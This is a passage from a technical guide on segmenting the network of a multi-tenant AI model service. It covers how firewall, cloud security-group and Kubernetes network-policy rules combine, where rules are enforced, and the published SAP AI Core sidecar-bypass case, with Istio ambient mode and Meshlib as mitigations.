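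A single unnecessary rule can undo much of the benefit. Suppose attacks travel only from a calling component to the one it calls, and an engineer adds a fifteenth connection to the example service so that the weight store can send error reports to the monitoring system. Every component that can reach the weight store can now reach the monitoring system and, through it, everything else. The number of reachable pairs rises from 17 to 42. Network configuration mistakes are common in practice. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications with lateral movement in mind and found 634 network misconfigurations, more than two per application. These may include problems other than unnecessary rules. The applications came from six organisations, including IT companies and public bodies, so professionals make these mistakes too.

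Premise 2 concerns the *enforcement point*, the place where software applies a rule to traffic. An attacker who can change the rules there, or delete them through the control plane, can turn the example service back into a flat network with 56 reachable pairs, however carefully the operator chose the fourteen permitted connections.

Premise 3 is the hardest to satisfy, because a component that has to accept a caller's requests has to accept them even after the caller is compromised. *Meshlib* (2026) gives the example of a login service that is allowed to call an account-management service. An attacker who takes over the login service can use the same connection to create new users. Rules based only on addresses and port numbers can't separate that request from a legitimate one, a weakness that Zero Networks also points out. Rules based on the content of the request can stop the login service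 from creating users, but not from sending a harmful request that looks like a normal one. The attackers who went from a LiteLLM gateway to its database in 2026 likewise used a connection that the gateway needed.

Credentials form a graph with different edges from the network's, so Taipale and Lainio (2026) model the two graphs separately in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*. They point out that components in separate network segments can still trust the same issuer, the system that creates their credentials. An attacker who takes over that issuer can pose as any component that depends on it. Some credentials also work outside the service's internal network. If the weight store keeps its files in cloud storage, an attacker with a stolen storage key may be able to read them through the cloud provider's interface without connecting to the weight store.

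Premise 5 fails whenever components in different segments run on the same node and share its kernel. If Kubernetes has placed the upload worker and vector store B on the same node, an attacker who breaks out of the worker's container may be able to read tenant B's documents from the node's memory or disk. The graph of permitted connections has no edge for this route, so the operator has to find it by checking which pods share a node.

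## How firewall, security-group and network-policy rules work

The containment argument assumes that the rules allow only the connections a service needs. Those connections are easy to list, and the example service has only fourteen. But firewalls, cloud networks and Kubernetes combine rules in different ways, and an operator who misjudges how they combine can leave far more connections open.

### How a rule matches a packet

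Computers send data over a network in packets. A packet's header contains the sender's address, the receiver's address and the protocol, usually TCP or UDP. TCP sets up a connection before it carries data, and most calls between components use it. UDP sends single messages without setup, which suits short exchanges such as name lookups. Both protocols add port numbers, which identify the program at each end. A vector store might answer document queries on port 6333 and requests for load figures on port 9090.

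A firewall rule combines conditions on the source, destination, protocol and destination port with an action, such as allow or block. For example, a rule that allows TCP from model server A to vector store A on port 6333 applies only to packets that match all four fields, regardless of what the caller requests. The source and destination can also be address ranges, such as 10.0.0.0/24, which covers the 256 addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255. Traditional firewalls apply the first matching rule in an ordered list, so the operator sets up default deny by ending the list with a rule that blocks everything.

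### Why replies need no rule of their own

Suppose model server A, at address 10.0.1.5, queries vector store A on port 6333, and model server A's operating system picks temporary port 51000 for its end of the connection. The reply then goes from port 6333 on vector store A to port 51000 on 10.0.1.5. The operator has no rule that lets vector store A send anything to model server A, and doesn't want one.

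Connection tracking solves this problem. A filter that tracks connections, called a stateful filter, keeps a table of open connections and adds an entry when the first packet of a new connection passes the rules. Later packets of that connection can pass in both directions. If vector store A tries to open a connection of its own to model server A, the table has no entry for it, so the filter checks the rules and blocks the attempt.

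A stateless filter checks each packet separately. To let replies through, the operator has to allow packets from vector store A to any temporary port that model server A might use. Bufalino and colleagues give 32,768 to 60,999, or 28,232 ports, as an example of the range an operating system reserves. That rule would let an attacker in vector store A connect to any program on model server A that listens on one of those ports. The directed edges in the graph of the example service therefore assume stateful filtering.

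Because security groups track connections, deleting a rule does not immediately interrupt the connections it allowed, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. They stay open until they time out, which by default takes five days without traffic on most machine types and 350 seconds on the newest. An attacker who keeps sending data can therefore stay connected after the operator removes the rule. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy ends existing connections depends on the network software the operator has installed. The tracking table also has a maximum size, and when it is full the machine drops packets because it can't track new connections.

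### Security groups

A *security group* is a cloud provider's set of allow rules attached to a machine's or workload's network interface. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new group has no incoming rules, so it blocks all incoming connections, but it has an outgoing rule that allows everything. Writing only incoming rules protects the components from each other but still lets the upload worker send stolen files anywhere on the internet. To prevent that, the operator must delete the default outgoing rule and list the permitted destinations.

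A machine can belong to several groups, and the cloud allows a connection if any of them allows it. The permitted connections are the union of the groups' rules:

*Allowed* = *A*(*G*₁) ∪ *A*(*G*₂) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*G*ₙ),

where *A*(*G*) is the set of connections that group *G* allows. Since no group can contain a deny rule, attaching another group can only widen access. Suppose an engineer attaches a debugging group to vector store B for an afternoon, and the group allows every internal address on every port. If the engineer forgets to detach it, the careful rule that admits only model server B is still there but no longer restricts anything. An operator therefore has to read all of a machine's groups together to know who can connect to it.

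A rule can also name another group as its source. For example, vector store B's group might allow TCP on port 6333 from the group "model-server-b". If the operator adds five more copies of model server B to that group, they can all connect without any change to the rules, and the rule still counts only once towards the group's rule limit. If the operator routes traffic between two subnets through an inspection appliance, the reference stops working and the rules have to list addresses instead.

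Security groups are often too coarse for a Kubernetes cluster. A group attached to a node normally covers every pod on that node, so it can't apply different rules to the upload worker and a vector store running there.

### Subnet access lists

A subnet is a block of addresses within a cloud network. A network access control list filters traffic at the subnet's border, and AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists* describes rules that work very differently from those of security groups. Each rule can allow or deny traffic and has a number from 1 to 32766. AWS checks the rules from the lowest number up and stops at the first match. If rule 100 allows the whole internal network and rule 200 denies one compromised machine in it, the denial never takes effect unless the two numbers are swapped.

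Access lists are stateless, so replies need their own rules. Being stateless also makes them useful in an emergency, because a new deny rule breaks connections that are already open. But an access list applies only to traffic that enters or leaves the subnet, so if both tenants' components are in one subnet, it has no effect on a call from model server A to vector store B.

| | Security group | Subnet access list | Kubernetes network policy |
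|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | A network interface | The border of a subnet | Pods selected by label |
| Possible actions | Allow | Allow or deny | Allow |
| How rules combine | Union | Lowest-numbered match wins | Union |
| Replies | Automatic | Need their own rule | Automatic |

An operator can use both cloud mechanisms, since a packet between subnets has to pass both. If each tenant has its own subnet, a rule denying traffic between tenant A's subnet and tenant B's would block that traffic even if an overly generous security group allowed it. Neither mechanism filters calls to the metadata service, from which attackers took credentials in the MLflow attacks, so operators have to restrict those calls by other means.

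### Kubernetes network policies, step by step

Network policies select pods by their labels, which are short key-value pairs attached to pods and namespaces, such as "role: vector-store". Kubernetes specifies that a connection from one pod to another needs permission at both ends. For a sender *s* and a receiver *d*:

*allowed*(*s*, *d*) = *out*(*s*, *d*) and *in*(*s*, *d*).

The outgoing check, *out*(*s*, *d*), succeeds if no policy selects *s* for outgoing traffic, or if at least one policy that selects it allows connections to *d*. The incoming check works the same way for the policies that select *d*.

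In the example service without any policies, both checks always succeed and all 56 connections are open. Suppose the operator starts with the most valuable data, in vector store B, and writes one policy for that store that admits only model server B and the monitoring system. The policy closes five of the seven connections into the store. The other 49 connections stay open because no policy selects their receivers, so 51 of the 56 are still open.

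To close the rest, the operator adds a default-deny policy to each namespace that selects every pod there and allows no traffic. Further policies then open the fourteen necessary connections one at a time. Their order doesn't matter, because Kubernetes combines them by union, as the cloud does with security groups. For the same reason, a forgotten policy that allows all incoming traffic would cancel the default deny on that traffic for the pods it selects.

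Default deny for outgoing traffic also blocks name lookups. A model server that is allowed to connect to its vector store still fails if it can't translate the store's name into an address. The operator needs another rule that lets pods reach the cluster's name service. Without it, the other rules can look broken even when they are correct.

Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them, and some plugins don't support policies. The cluster still accepts policies in that case, but they have no effect, so an operator can have a complete list of policies and an unsegmented network. The simplest check is to try a connection that the policies should block.

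Even with a suitable plugin, policies don't control all traffic. A node can always connect to the pods that run on it. Most plugins don't apply policies to pods that use their node's network address instead of their own. If an engineer creates a policy and a pod at about the same time, the pod may run unprotected until the plugin has processed the policy. Policies cover only TCP, UDP and a less common protocol called SCTP, and plugins differ in how they handle other traffic.

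### The rules for the example service

The operator puts the gateway, upload worker, weight store and monitoring system in a namespace called "shared". Model server A and vector store A go in "tenant-a", and their counterparts in "tenant-b". Model servers accept prompts on port 8000, vector stores accept queries on 6333, the weight store serves files on 9000, and every component except the monitoring system reports measurements on 9090. The port numbers are arbitrary, and all the rules use TCP.

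| Component | Outgoing connections allowed | Incoming connections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Model servers A and B on 8000 | Monitoring system on 9090 |
| Model server A | Vector store A on 6333, weight store on 9000 | Gateway on 8000, monitoring system on 9090 |
| Model server B | Vector store B on 6333, weight store on 9000 | Gateway on 8000, monitoring system on 9090 |
| Vector store A | None | Model server A on 6333, monitoring system on 9090 |
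| Vector store B | None | Model server B on 6333, monitoring system on 9090 |
| Upload worker | Weight store on 9000 | Monitoring system on 9090 |
| Weight store | None | Model servers A and B and upload worker on 9000, monitoring system on 9090 |
| Monitoring system | The seven other components on 9090 | None |

Each of the fourteen connections has one entry at the sender and one at the receiver, for a total of 28. The gateway and the upload worker also need rules for north-south traffic from users. The five components that open connections need access to the name service, but the two vector stores and the weight store do not.

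The policy for vector store B looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: vector-store
  namespace: tenant-b
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: vector-store
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          role: model-server
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 6333
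  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: shared
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          role: monitoring
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 9090
```

The first "podSelector" selects the pods that the policy protects. "Ingress" means incoming traffic and "Egress" means outgoing traffic. The policy covers outgoing traffic but lists no permitted destinations, so vector store B cannot open any connection. The first incoming rule specifies no namespace, so it admits only pods in tenant-b. The second admits pods in the shared namespace that have the monitoring label.

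### One allowed connection and one blocked connection

A user of tenant A asks a question, and model server A needs documents from vector store A to answer it. The server first queries the name service for the store's address, and its outgoing rules permit this query. It then sends the opening packet to that address on TCP port 6333. The outgoing check succeeds because model server A's policy allows connections to vector stores in its own namespace on that port. The incoming check succeeds because vector store A's policy allows connections from model servers in tenant-a. The filter records the connection, so the store can send the documents back over it even though vector store A has no outgoing permissions.

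Suppose an attacker has taken over model server A and tries to connect to vector store B. The name lookup still works, so the attacker learns the address. The opening packet has the same protocol and port as before, and vector store B has the same role label as vector store A. But the rule in model server A's policy covers only that server's namespace, and vector store B is in tenant-b. No other outgoing rule matches, so the filter drops the packet.

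In a cluster with only incoming rules, no policy would select model server A for outgoing traffic, so the packet would pass the first check. It would still fail the second, because vector store B accepts queries only from model servers in tenant-b and measurement requests only from the monitoring system.

### The dash that turns "and" into "or"

In the policy for vector store B, the rule for the monitoring system has a namespace condition and a pod condition ("podSelector") in a single list item, so a caller has to meet both. In YAML, the format of these files, a dash begins a new item. If an engineer types a dash before that "podSelector", Kubernetes treats the two conditions as separate sources, and the rule admits every pod in the shared namespace, as well as any pod in tenant-b with the monitoring label.

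The gateway, the upload worker and the weight store could now pass vector store B's incoming check on port 9090. Their own outgoing rules would still stop them, because none of those rules lists vector store B. But if the operator had written only incoming rules, the dash would open all three connections. If attacks travel only from caller to called component, the number of reachable pairs would then rise from 17 to 20. An attacker could, for example, move from model server A through the weight store to vector store B, a route that separating the tenants should close.

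The mistake is easy to miss in review because both versions are valid and the monitoring system works with either. Engineers who are in doubt can have the cluster display how it interprets the policy, as the Kubernetes documentation recommends.

### Cluster-wide policies that can deny

Ordinary network policies have two gaps that matter to an operator with many tenants. Each policy applies to one namespace, so the pods in a new namespace are open until somebody adds a default-deny policy there. Policies also have no explicit deny rules, so a central security team can't use its own policy to block traffic that a careless policy allows.

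The Kubernetes developers first tried to close these gaps with two objects, one for rules that take precedence over ordinary policies and one for defaults that ordinary policies override. Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) explains that the two were nearly identical and not worth the extra work, so the developers merged them into one object called ClusterNetworkPolicy. Seetharaman (2026), in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, announced its first release in June and named Calico and Kube-OVN among the network plugins that support it. It was still in alpha, so its design could change, and a beta was planned for around the KubeCon North America conference later that year.

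Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* describes how the new object works on Google's Kubernetes service. The network checks the Admin tier first, then ordinary network policies, then the Baseline tier. In the Admin and Baseline tiers, the first matching rule applies, and it can accept a connection, deny it or pass it to the next tier. According to SecurityBrief UK, security teams write the Admin rules, platform teams set a Baseline that denies everything, and developers write ordinary policies for their own services.

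The operator of the example service could add a rule in the Admin tier that denies traffic between tenant-a and tenant-b. No ordinary policy could then reopen that route by mistake. A rule in the Baseline tier that denies all incoming traffic would protect new namespaces from the start.

Traffic moves on to the Baseline tier only for pods that no ordinary policy selects. Once an ordinary policy selects a pod, it blocks whatever it doesn't allow, and a Baseline rule can't let that traffic back in. A design document from the Network Policy API project relies on this behaviour, noting that an ordinary policy automatically overrides a Baseline allowance. Google Cloud's description omits the distinction, suggesting that traffic moves on to the Baseline tier whenever no ordinary policy allows it.

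Once rules can explicitly deny traffic, their order matters again, as it does in subnet access lists. An overly permissive Admin rule is also worse than an overly permissive ordinary policy, because it allows the connection in every namespace it covers and no tenant's own policy can block it.

### Deriving rules from observed traffic

The example service is small enough that an operator can write its rules from the design. For a larger or older service, an operator can spend several weeks recording which components connect to each other, then turn the record into rules. Pod addresses change whenever a pod restarts, so the operator first replaces each address with the component's labels. Every observed combination of sender, receiver and port then becomes a candidate rule. Before enforcing the rules, the operator runs them in a permissive mode that reports violations without blocking anything.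 Ordinary Kubernetes policies have no such mode and can't log blocked connections, so the network plugin or another tool has to provide these features.

US government guidance recommends much the same order of work. The National Security Agency's (NSA's) *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), written mainly for military and defence systems, treats a map of data flows as the foundation for segmentation. Organisations first draw the map largely by hand and later automate it. The NSA illustrates the need with the 2013 breach of a US retailer, in which criminals stole a heating contractor's login details. The contractor had access to the retailer's network to monitor temperatures, and the attackers used that access to reach the payment terminals and steal details of about 40 million cards. In January 2026 the agency followed up with its *Zero Trust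 Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), which organises 152 activities into five phases, starting with Discovery.

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) divides the work into four phases: choose what to segment, find everything it depends on, decide on the rules, and deploy them. It suggests tracking communications to draw up an initial list of dependencies, then checking that the list is complete. One agency that CISA worked with started with systems that were easy to segment so that its staff could learn the method. The agency ran its new rules in permissive mode and used the alerts to refine them before enforcing them.

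Part One is a planning document and contains no rules for Kubernetes or any particular cloud. Operators of AI services have to work those out from the documentation of Kubernetes and their cloud provider. When Part One was released in July 2025, CISA promised a later technical guide with detailed implementation scenarios. The zero-trust guide that CISA (2026) published with other agencies in April covers operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment, so it is not that guide.

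Even carefully collected traffic records can also miss rare connections. Model server B may connect to the weight store only when it starts. If restarts happen at random and on average once a month, a two-week record has a 61% chance of containing no restarts. The operator would then leave out the rule that allows this connection, and the server would fail to load its model at the next restart. Recording for three months would reduce the chance to about 5%.

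The opposite error, allowing a connection that should be blocked, is more dangerous. A record contains every connection that took place, including those made by a forgotten test script or an attacker already inside, and automatic conversion would turn them into permanent rules. Someone who knows the service therefore has to explain each connection before it becomes a rule.

Some programs also pick a new port each time they start. Bufalino and colleagues warn that tools that learn from traffic will write rules for ports the program no longer uses after a restart. An operator can avoid this by setting a fixed port if the program permits it. Otherwise, the rule has to allow a wide range of ports. Operators still need to observe which ports a program opens, because Kubernetes doesn't check the ports declared in configuration files. Across 287 applications, Bufalino and colleagues found 188 cases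 of open ports that the configuration did not mention and 67 cases of declared ports that were not open.

### Why labels need protection

Network policies identify pods by their labels, so anyone who can assign labels can grant access. Vector store B admits any pod in tenant-b labelled "role: model-server". An attacker with permission to create pods in that namespace could start one with this label and query the documents without changing any policy.

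An attacker who controls only a program inside a container usually can't change labels, because that requires access to the Kubernetes API. Engineers and automated deployment tools have that access, so an operator should limit which of them can create or relabel pods in each namespace. The operator should also limit who can change namespace labels. The one exception is the label that contains the namespace's name, which Kubernetes sets itself and nobody can change. The policy for vector store B uses that label to identify the shared namespace. Security groups have the same weakness, and AWS recommends allowing only specific users and programs to create or modify them.

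Labels can also overlap by accident. In Thanos, a set of add-ons for a popular monitoring system, Bufalino and colleagues found the same label on two components, one handling outside users and the other processing queries internally. An attacker in either could receive requests meant for the other. Kubernetes has no built-in check for such collisions, and they can also let a pod bypass a network policy. In the example service, both vector stores have the same role label and only their namespaces distinguish them, so a policy that selected vector stores in all namespaces would cover both tenants.

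### Are the rules too complex to keep correct?

One objection to fine-grained segmentation is the number of entries it needs. Eight components already need 28, and with 50 tenants the same design has 254 necessary connections and therefore 508 entries. Engineers also change services every week. Because a missing entry causes an obvious outage, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attacker finds it, an engineer under pressure to restore a service may well write a rule that allows too much. CISA acknowledges that fine-grained segments are challenging to develop, deploy and maintain, and that coarse ones are easier to manage.

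Bufalino and colleagues' findings seem to support the critics. They examined 287 applications and found at least one network misconfiguration in 259. They then enabled the network policies in the 101 applications that included them, but in 18 of those, other pods could still reach ports that should have been closed. In some cases a strict policy had no effect because it applied to a pod that used its node's network address. None of the eleven existing checking tools they tried detected undeclared open ports.

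But the most common misconfiguration, found in 241 of the applications, was having no active network policy. Those operators had a flat network, which segmentation is meant to replace, so these cases don't show that rules become too complex to maintain. Bufalino and colleagues conclude that switching on policies did not fix the misconfigurations in most cases, but their counts are more encouraging. In 83 of the 101 applications, no misconfigured port was still reachable, although some of the 83 may have had no such port to begin with.

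Ready-made packages had misconfigurations and lacked active network policies much more often than software that organisations configured for themselves. Two suppliers of such packages accounted for 209 of the applications. All 209 had a misconfiguration, and 207 had no active network policy. The other 46 applications in this comparison were Wikimedia's and the European Environment Agency's own software, which they configured themselves. Of these, 18 had a misconfiguration and two had no active policy. Bufalino and colleagues explain that suppliers favour a wide range of features over strict defaults because they want many people to adopt their packages. An operator who writes rules for its own model service is in a position closer to Wikimedia's, but if it installs its vector store or monitoring system from a public package, it should check the supplied rules before relying on them.

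Writing a rule for each connection at both ends also helps. Suppose each entry has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. An unwanted connection opens only if both ends wrongly allow it, a 0.04% chance. A necessary connection fails if either end leaves it out, a chance of about 4%. Errors are therefore about a hundred times more likely to visibly break a necessary connection than to allow an unwanted one. The real ratio will be lower, since an engineer who misunderstands the service may make the same mistake at both ends.

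Labels also reduce the work of writing these entries, because one policy text can serve every tenant. The policy for vector store B would work for vector store A with only the namespace name changed. The example service needs six policy texts, one for each kind of component, and a seventh for default deny. With 50 tenants, software would generate 155 policies from these seven. The NSA recommends central management to reduce human error as a network grows, but warns that the central controller becomes a priority target. A mistake in one of the seven texts would be repeated in every namespace that uses it, so each change deserves a second reviewer and a test that model server A still can't connect to vector store B.

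## Where a rule is enforced and who can switch it off

The second premise of the containment argument is that an attacker who takes over a component cannot switch off the rules that confine it. This depends on the enforcement point, which is where software or hardware applies the rules to traffic. Suppose the operator of the example service wants to block the upload worker from reaching vector store B. The check could run in the worker's own program, in a helper program in the same pod, in the node's kernel, in the cloud provider's network, or on a separate network card. The rule might read the same in all five places, but an attacker in the worker could immediately disable a check in the worker's own program and would have to break into much more to disable one on a separate network card.

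| Enforcement point | What an attacker must control to disable it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the program | The program | Whole requests, after the program has parsed them |
| Proxy in the same pod | The pod | Whole requests, in protocols the proxy understands |
| Node's kernel | The node | Sending and receiving pods, addresses, ports |
| Cloud network | The provider's network equipment | Network interfaces, addresses, ports |
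| Separate network card or switch | The card or switch | Addresses, ports |

Checks further from the program are harder to disable but usually inspect less of the traffic. An attacker can also leave the enforcement point alone and change a network policy through the Kubernetes API, or a security group through the cloud provider's API.

### A proxy in the same pod

A *service mesh* is software that manages the connections between components. It typically encrypts them, checks the identity of each end and applies rules about which components may call which others. In the most common design, the mesh adds a small proxy called a *sidecar* to each pod and changes the pod's network settings so that traffic passes through it. Because a sidecar reads whole requests, it can let model server A read files from the weight store but stop it from replacing them.

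However, the proxy and the program behind it may interpret the same request differently. *Security Best Practices* from Istio, a popular open-source mesh, warns that a proxy can fail to block a forbidden path if the caller writes it in an unusual way that the program still accepts. It therefore recommends rules that list the allowed paths, so that the proxy rejects all others.

A sidecar offers little protection against the pod it runs in. Istio describes a "minimal security boundary" between the sidecar and the program in its pod, and says the program may be able to remove the traffic redirection or replace the sidecar proxy. Istio's *Security Model* tells operators to assume that an attacker who compromises a program also controls its sidecar, including the private key that proves the program's identity. The attacker still can't bypass another pod's sidecar.

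An attacker in the upload worker could therefore ignore the worker's outgoing rules, but vector store B's sidecar would still refuse the connection. This is a second reason, besides catching mistakes, to write a rule at both ends. The receiver's rule works only if the receiver has a sidecar, and a database or file share that the cloud provider runs outside the cluster usually has none. It also can't stop an attacker from sending stolen files to a server they control on the internet. Istio calls its own setting for blocking undeclared destinations "best-effort". To enforce such a limit, the operator has to send outgoing traffic through a separate gateway and add a network policy that blocks traffic that bypasses it.

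### The node's kernel

Network plugins usually enforce Kubernetes network policies in the node's kernel. Cilium, which *Meshlib* describes as the dominant plugin in production clusters, loads small programs into the kernel to check every pod's packets. An attacker inside a container can't change these programs without first escaping to the node. The kernel also identifies which pod a packet came from, so it can apply different rules to two pods on one node, and a compromised program can't impersonate another pod.

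The kernel accepts an eBPF program only after verifying that it is safe and will finish in a bounded time. Most request parsing can't meet these requirements, so Cilium sends traffic that must be filtered by content to a proxy shared by the whole node. An attacker who takes over a node can remove the rules for every pod on it.

### The cloud network

Security groups remain in force even if an attacker controls the whole node. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS runs its network functions on cards physically separate from the main board where customers' programs run, and these cards control all access to the outside network. The network also drops traffic from any address that AWS has not assigned to the machine, so a compromised node can't pose as a different one.

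This enforcement point often can't tell pods apart, because pods share their node's security groups by default. AWS's *Security Groups Per Pod* calls this arrangement too coarse. Suppose Kubernetes places the upload worker and model server B on one node and vector store B on another. Any group that admits model server B to the store also admits the worker. If the worker and the store are instead on the same node, the traffic between them may never reach the cloud network.

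AWS (2020) let customers assign security groups to individual pods. Each such pod gets its own virtual network interface, and a mid-sized m5.large machine supports up to nine. The node decides which pod's packets go to which interface, so an attacker who controls the node can probably use the permissions of all its pods, but not those of pods on other nodes.

Adding a second enforcement point can disable the first. In AWS's default "strict" mode, the Calico plugin's network policies don't apply to pods with their own security groups, so an operator who adds pod-level groups as extra protection could lose the rules that already separated the pods. AWS recommends its "standard" mode for clusters that use both Calico policies and pod-level groups. But in that mode, traffic leaving the customer's virtual network follows the node's groups instead of the pod's, so the outgoing limits on the upload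 worker may be looser than those set in its own group.

### A separate network card

Some AI clouds rent whole machines to tenants. The tenant then controls the kernel, so the operator can't rely on rules enforced there. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its software for managing such clusters lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as its first design principle. The software enforces isolation on BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system.

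NVIDIA's *Network Security Groups* describes the rules on these cards. Tenants write rules for their own machines, and the operator can add rules that the card checks first, so a tenant can't permit what the operator forbids. The operator can also use these rules to guarantee access to something every tenant needs, such as a package mirror. The rules match addresses, protocols and ports. They can't yet refer to a tenant's network by name, so the operator must keep the address ranges up to date.

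A separate card protects the rules only if the machine can't reconfigure it. In the default modes listed in NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, an administrator on the machine can switch a BlueField-3 card to a mode in which its processors are inactive, and the change takes effect after a reset. An attacker with the same privileges could do this too. Only Zero Trust mode prevents the machine from reconfiguring the card, and the operator has to turn it on.

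GPU clusters also tend to have more than one network. Besides Ethernet, they may use InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, and NVLink, which connects GPUs directly. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains that each needs its own isolation mechanism, and that operators configure and verify the three separately. Two tenants separated by the Ethernet rules could still be connected over InfiniBand.

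### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core lets customers train and run AI models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers started with an ordinary customer account and gained control of the service's Kubernetes cluster. Wiz sells cloud security, but the facts are not in dispute because SAP acknowledged and fixed the vulnerabilities.

The researchers submitted their own code as a training job, which SAP's platform ran in a new pod. An Istio sidecar in the pod blocked the job's access to almost all of the internal network, and the platform rejected dangerous settings such as running the job as root.

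But customers could choose other settings, and SAP had overlooked two. One gave the job access to the sidecar proxy's configuration, including a token for the mesh's central server. The other let the job run as the same user as the proxy. The proxy's traffic has to be exempt from redirection, since it would otherwise loop back forever, and running as the same user gave the job the same exemption. The researchers had removed their own network restrictions without escaping from the container.

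They scanned the internal network and found several services that trusted anyone who could connect:

- The logging system returned its full configuration, including keys to cloud storage that held logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods. SAP said its own logs were not sensitive.
- Six file shares required no credentials. They contained customers' code and training data, sorted by customer ID.
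- A server for installing software on the cluster accepted commands without a login. Its stored settings included credentials to read and change SAP's internal software images.

The researchers escalated a data leak into a takeover by using the installation server to install a package that created a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster. They could then have entered other customers' pods and altered their models. They could also read, in plain text, the credentials that customers had stored for outside services, such as their own AWS accounts and databases. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

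Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024 and SAP released a first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later the researchers got around that fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, and Wiz published the research on 17 July.

### Three controls that would have limited the attack

*Admission control* is the step at which Kubernetes checks a request to create or change an object and can reject it. SAP used admission control, and the job would have stayed behind its proxy if the rules had also covered the two overlooked settings. A list of forbidden settings protects only against those the operator thought of. It is safer to let customers choose a few things, such as the program and the number of GPUs, and have the platform write the rest of the pod's configuration. *Securing Istio* similarly recommends that a platform team deploy programs so that other teams can't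 edit pods directly. It also suggests rejecting any pod that claims the proxy's user identity.

Enforcing the rules outside the pod would have made the two settings much less useful. A default-deny network policy in the node's kernel would have dropped the job's connections to the logging system, the file shares and the installation server, whichever user the job ran as. The researchers would have needed access to the node to remove that policy. The mesh's central server would probably have remained reachable, because the sidecar gets its configuration there, so the researchers might still have used the stolen token to learn something about the internal network.

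Authentication on internal services would have worked even after the network rules failed. The file shares would have refused an unknown client, and the installation server would not have created the administrator's pod. Wiz believes hardening these services could have reduced the takeover to "a minor security incident". But somebody has to configure authentication for each service, and SAP had missed at least three kinds of service.

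The network policy would probably have achieved the most for the least effort, since a default deny also covers services that nobody remembered to secure, but it can't replace the other two. Admission control has to reject pods that request the node's privileges, because such a pod could change the kernel's rules. Once the researchers had administrative rights over the cluster, they could also have deleted every network policy. According to Istio, an attacker who controls the Kubernetes API can likewise remove the mesh's rules or uninstall the mesh. Any service that can create administrators therefore needs its own login, even if the rules around it are good.

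### Moving the proxy out of the pod

Istio began offering an alternative to sidecars before Wiz's research. Istio's *Introducing Ambient Mesh*, from 2022, describes splitting the sidecar's work between two kinds of proxy. A proxy on each node, called ztunnel, encrypts connections and checks who is calling. Proxies called waypoints, which run in their own pods, apply the rules about the content of requests. The security reason for the change, according to Istio's *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive*, is that applications are complex and prone to flaws, and an attacker who takes over an application with a sidecar also gets the proxy and its keys.

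In this *ambient mode*, a job like Wiz's would have no proxy in its pod and no proxy token to steal. The separation is still incomplete. Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* explains that the settings that send traffic to the node's proxy are inside the pod's own network environment, and that an attacker who gets around the proxy also gets around its rules. An early version kept most of these settings on the node, but Istio moved them into the pod so that ambient mode would work with more network plugins. Containers can't normally change such settings, but admission control must again refuse pods that request the privilege to do so.

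A shared proxy also concentrates risk. Ztunnel holds the keys of every pod on its node, so an attacker who took it over could pose as any of those pods, but not as pods on other nodes. A compromised waypoint could read and change all the traffic it handles, which is a good reason to give tenants A and B separate ones. The early evidence on ztunnel is reassuring. Istio reports that outside auditors found no vulnerabilities in the code in 2025, and that their three findings concerned matters such as testing and dependencies.

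When operators combine ambient mode with network policies, the policies can control which pods connect, but the mesh has to control which ports they reach. Ambient mode sends all traffic between pods through a tunnel on port 15008, and the node enforces network policies outside the pod, before the proxy unpacks the tunnel. In the example service, model server B is allowed to call vector store B on port 6333, and the monitoring system is allowed to call it on port 9090, but the kernel handles both calls as traffic to port 15008. A network policy can still block the upload worker, because it can match on the calling pod, but only the mesh can stop the monitoring system from querying documents on port 6333.

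### Meshlib and enforcement inside the program

In August 2026, two researchers in Eindhoven proposed moving part of the enforcement in the opposite direction, into the program itself, to make requests faster. A proxy that applies content rules parses and checks each request before passing it on, and the program then parses it again. In the researchers' tests, Cilium's shared proxy roughly tripled the time a request took, and parsing accounted for 62 to 77% of the increase.

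*Meshlib* avoids the second parsing by adding a library to the receiving program. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. The library connects to the Cilium software on its node and reports that it is ready.
2. Cilium sends it the rules, along with a list that matches network addresses to the identities of pods.
3. The library confirms that it has installed them. Until then, requests continue to go through the node's proxy.
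4. Requests now go directly to the program. The web framework parses each one as usual, and the library checks the caller, method and path before any application code runs.

If the library shuts down, Cilium sends traffic back through the proxy. Programs without the library stay on the proxy, so an operator can convert them one by one. The kernel still checks which pods may connect at all.

The researchers compared Meshlib with Istio, Linkerd (another sidecar mesh) and unmodified Cilium on a simulated ticket-booking service. They wrote 126 rules for 37 components, and each rule let a caller use only the functions it needed. Meshlib had the lowest response times of the four, both on average and for the slowest 1% of requests, where its lead over unmodified Cilium was larger. Meshlib used the most memory, but the four systems differed by only a few hundred megabytes out of about 27 gigabytes.

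All of this ran on a single eight-core machine, and the booking service's databases became overloaded above 100 requests per second, so the results are weak evidence for how large clusters would perform. The library also exists only for Java programs built on the Spring Boot framework. The inference engine vLLM is written mainly in Python, so for now a model server that runs it would stay on the slower proxy. That may not matter much to users, since a language model often takes seconds to answer, so the proxy's delay would be a small part of the wait. Fast lookups in a vector store would benefit more from switching to the library.

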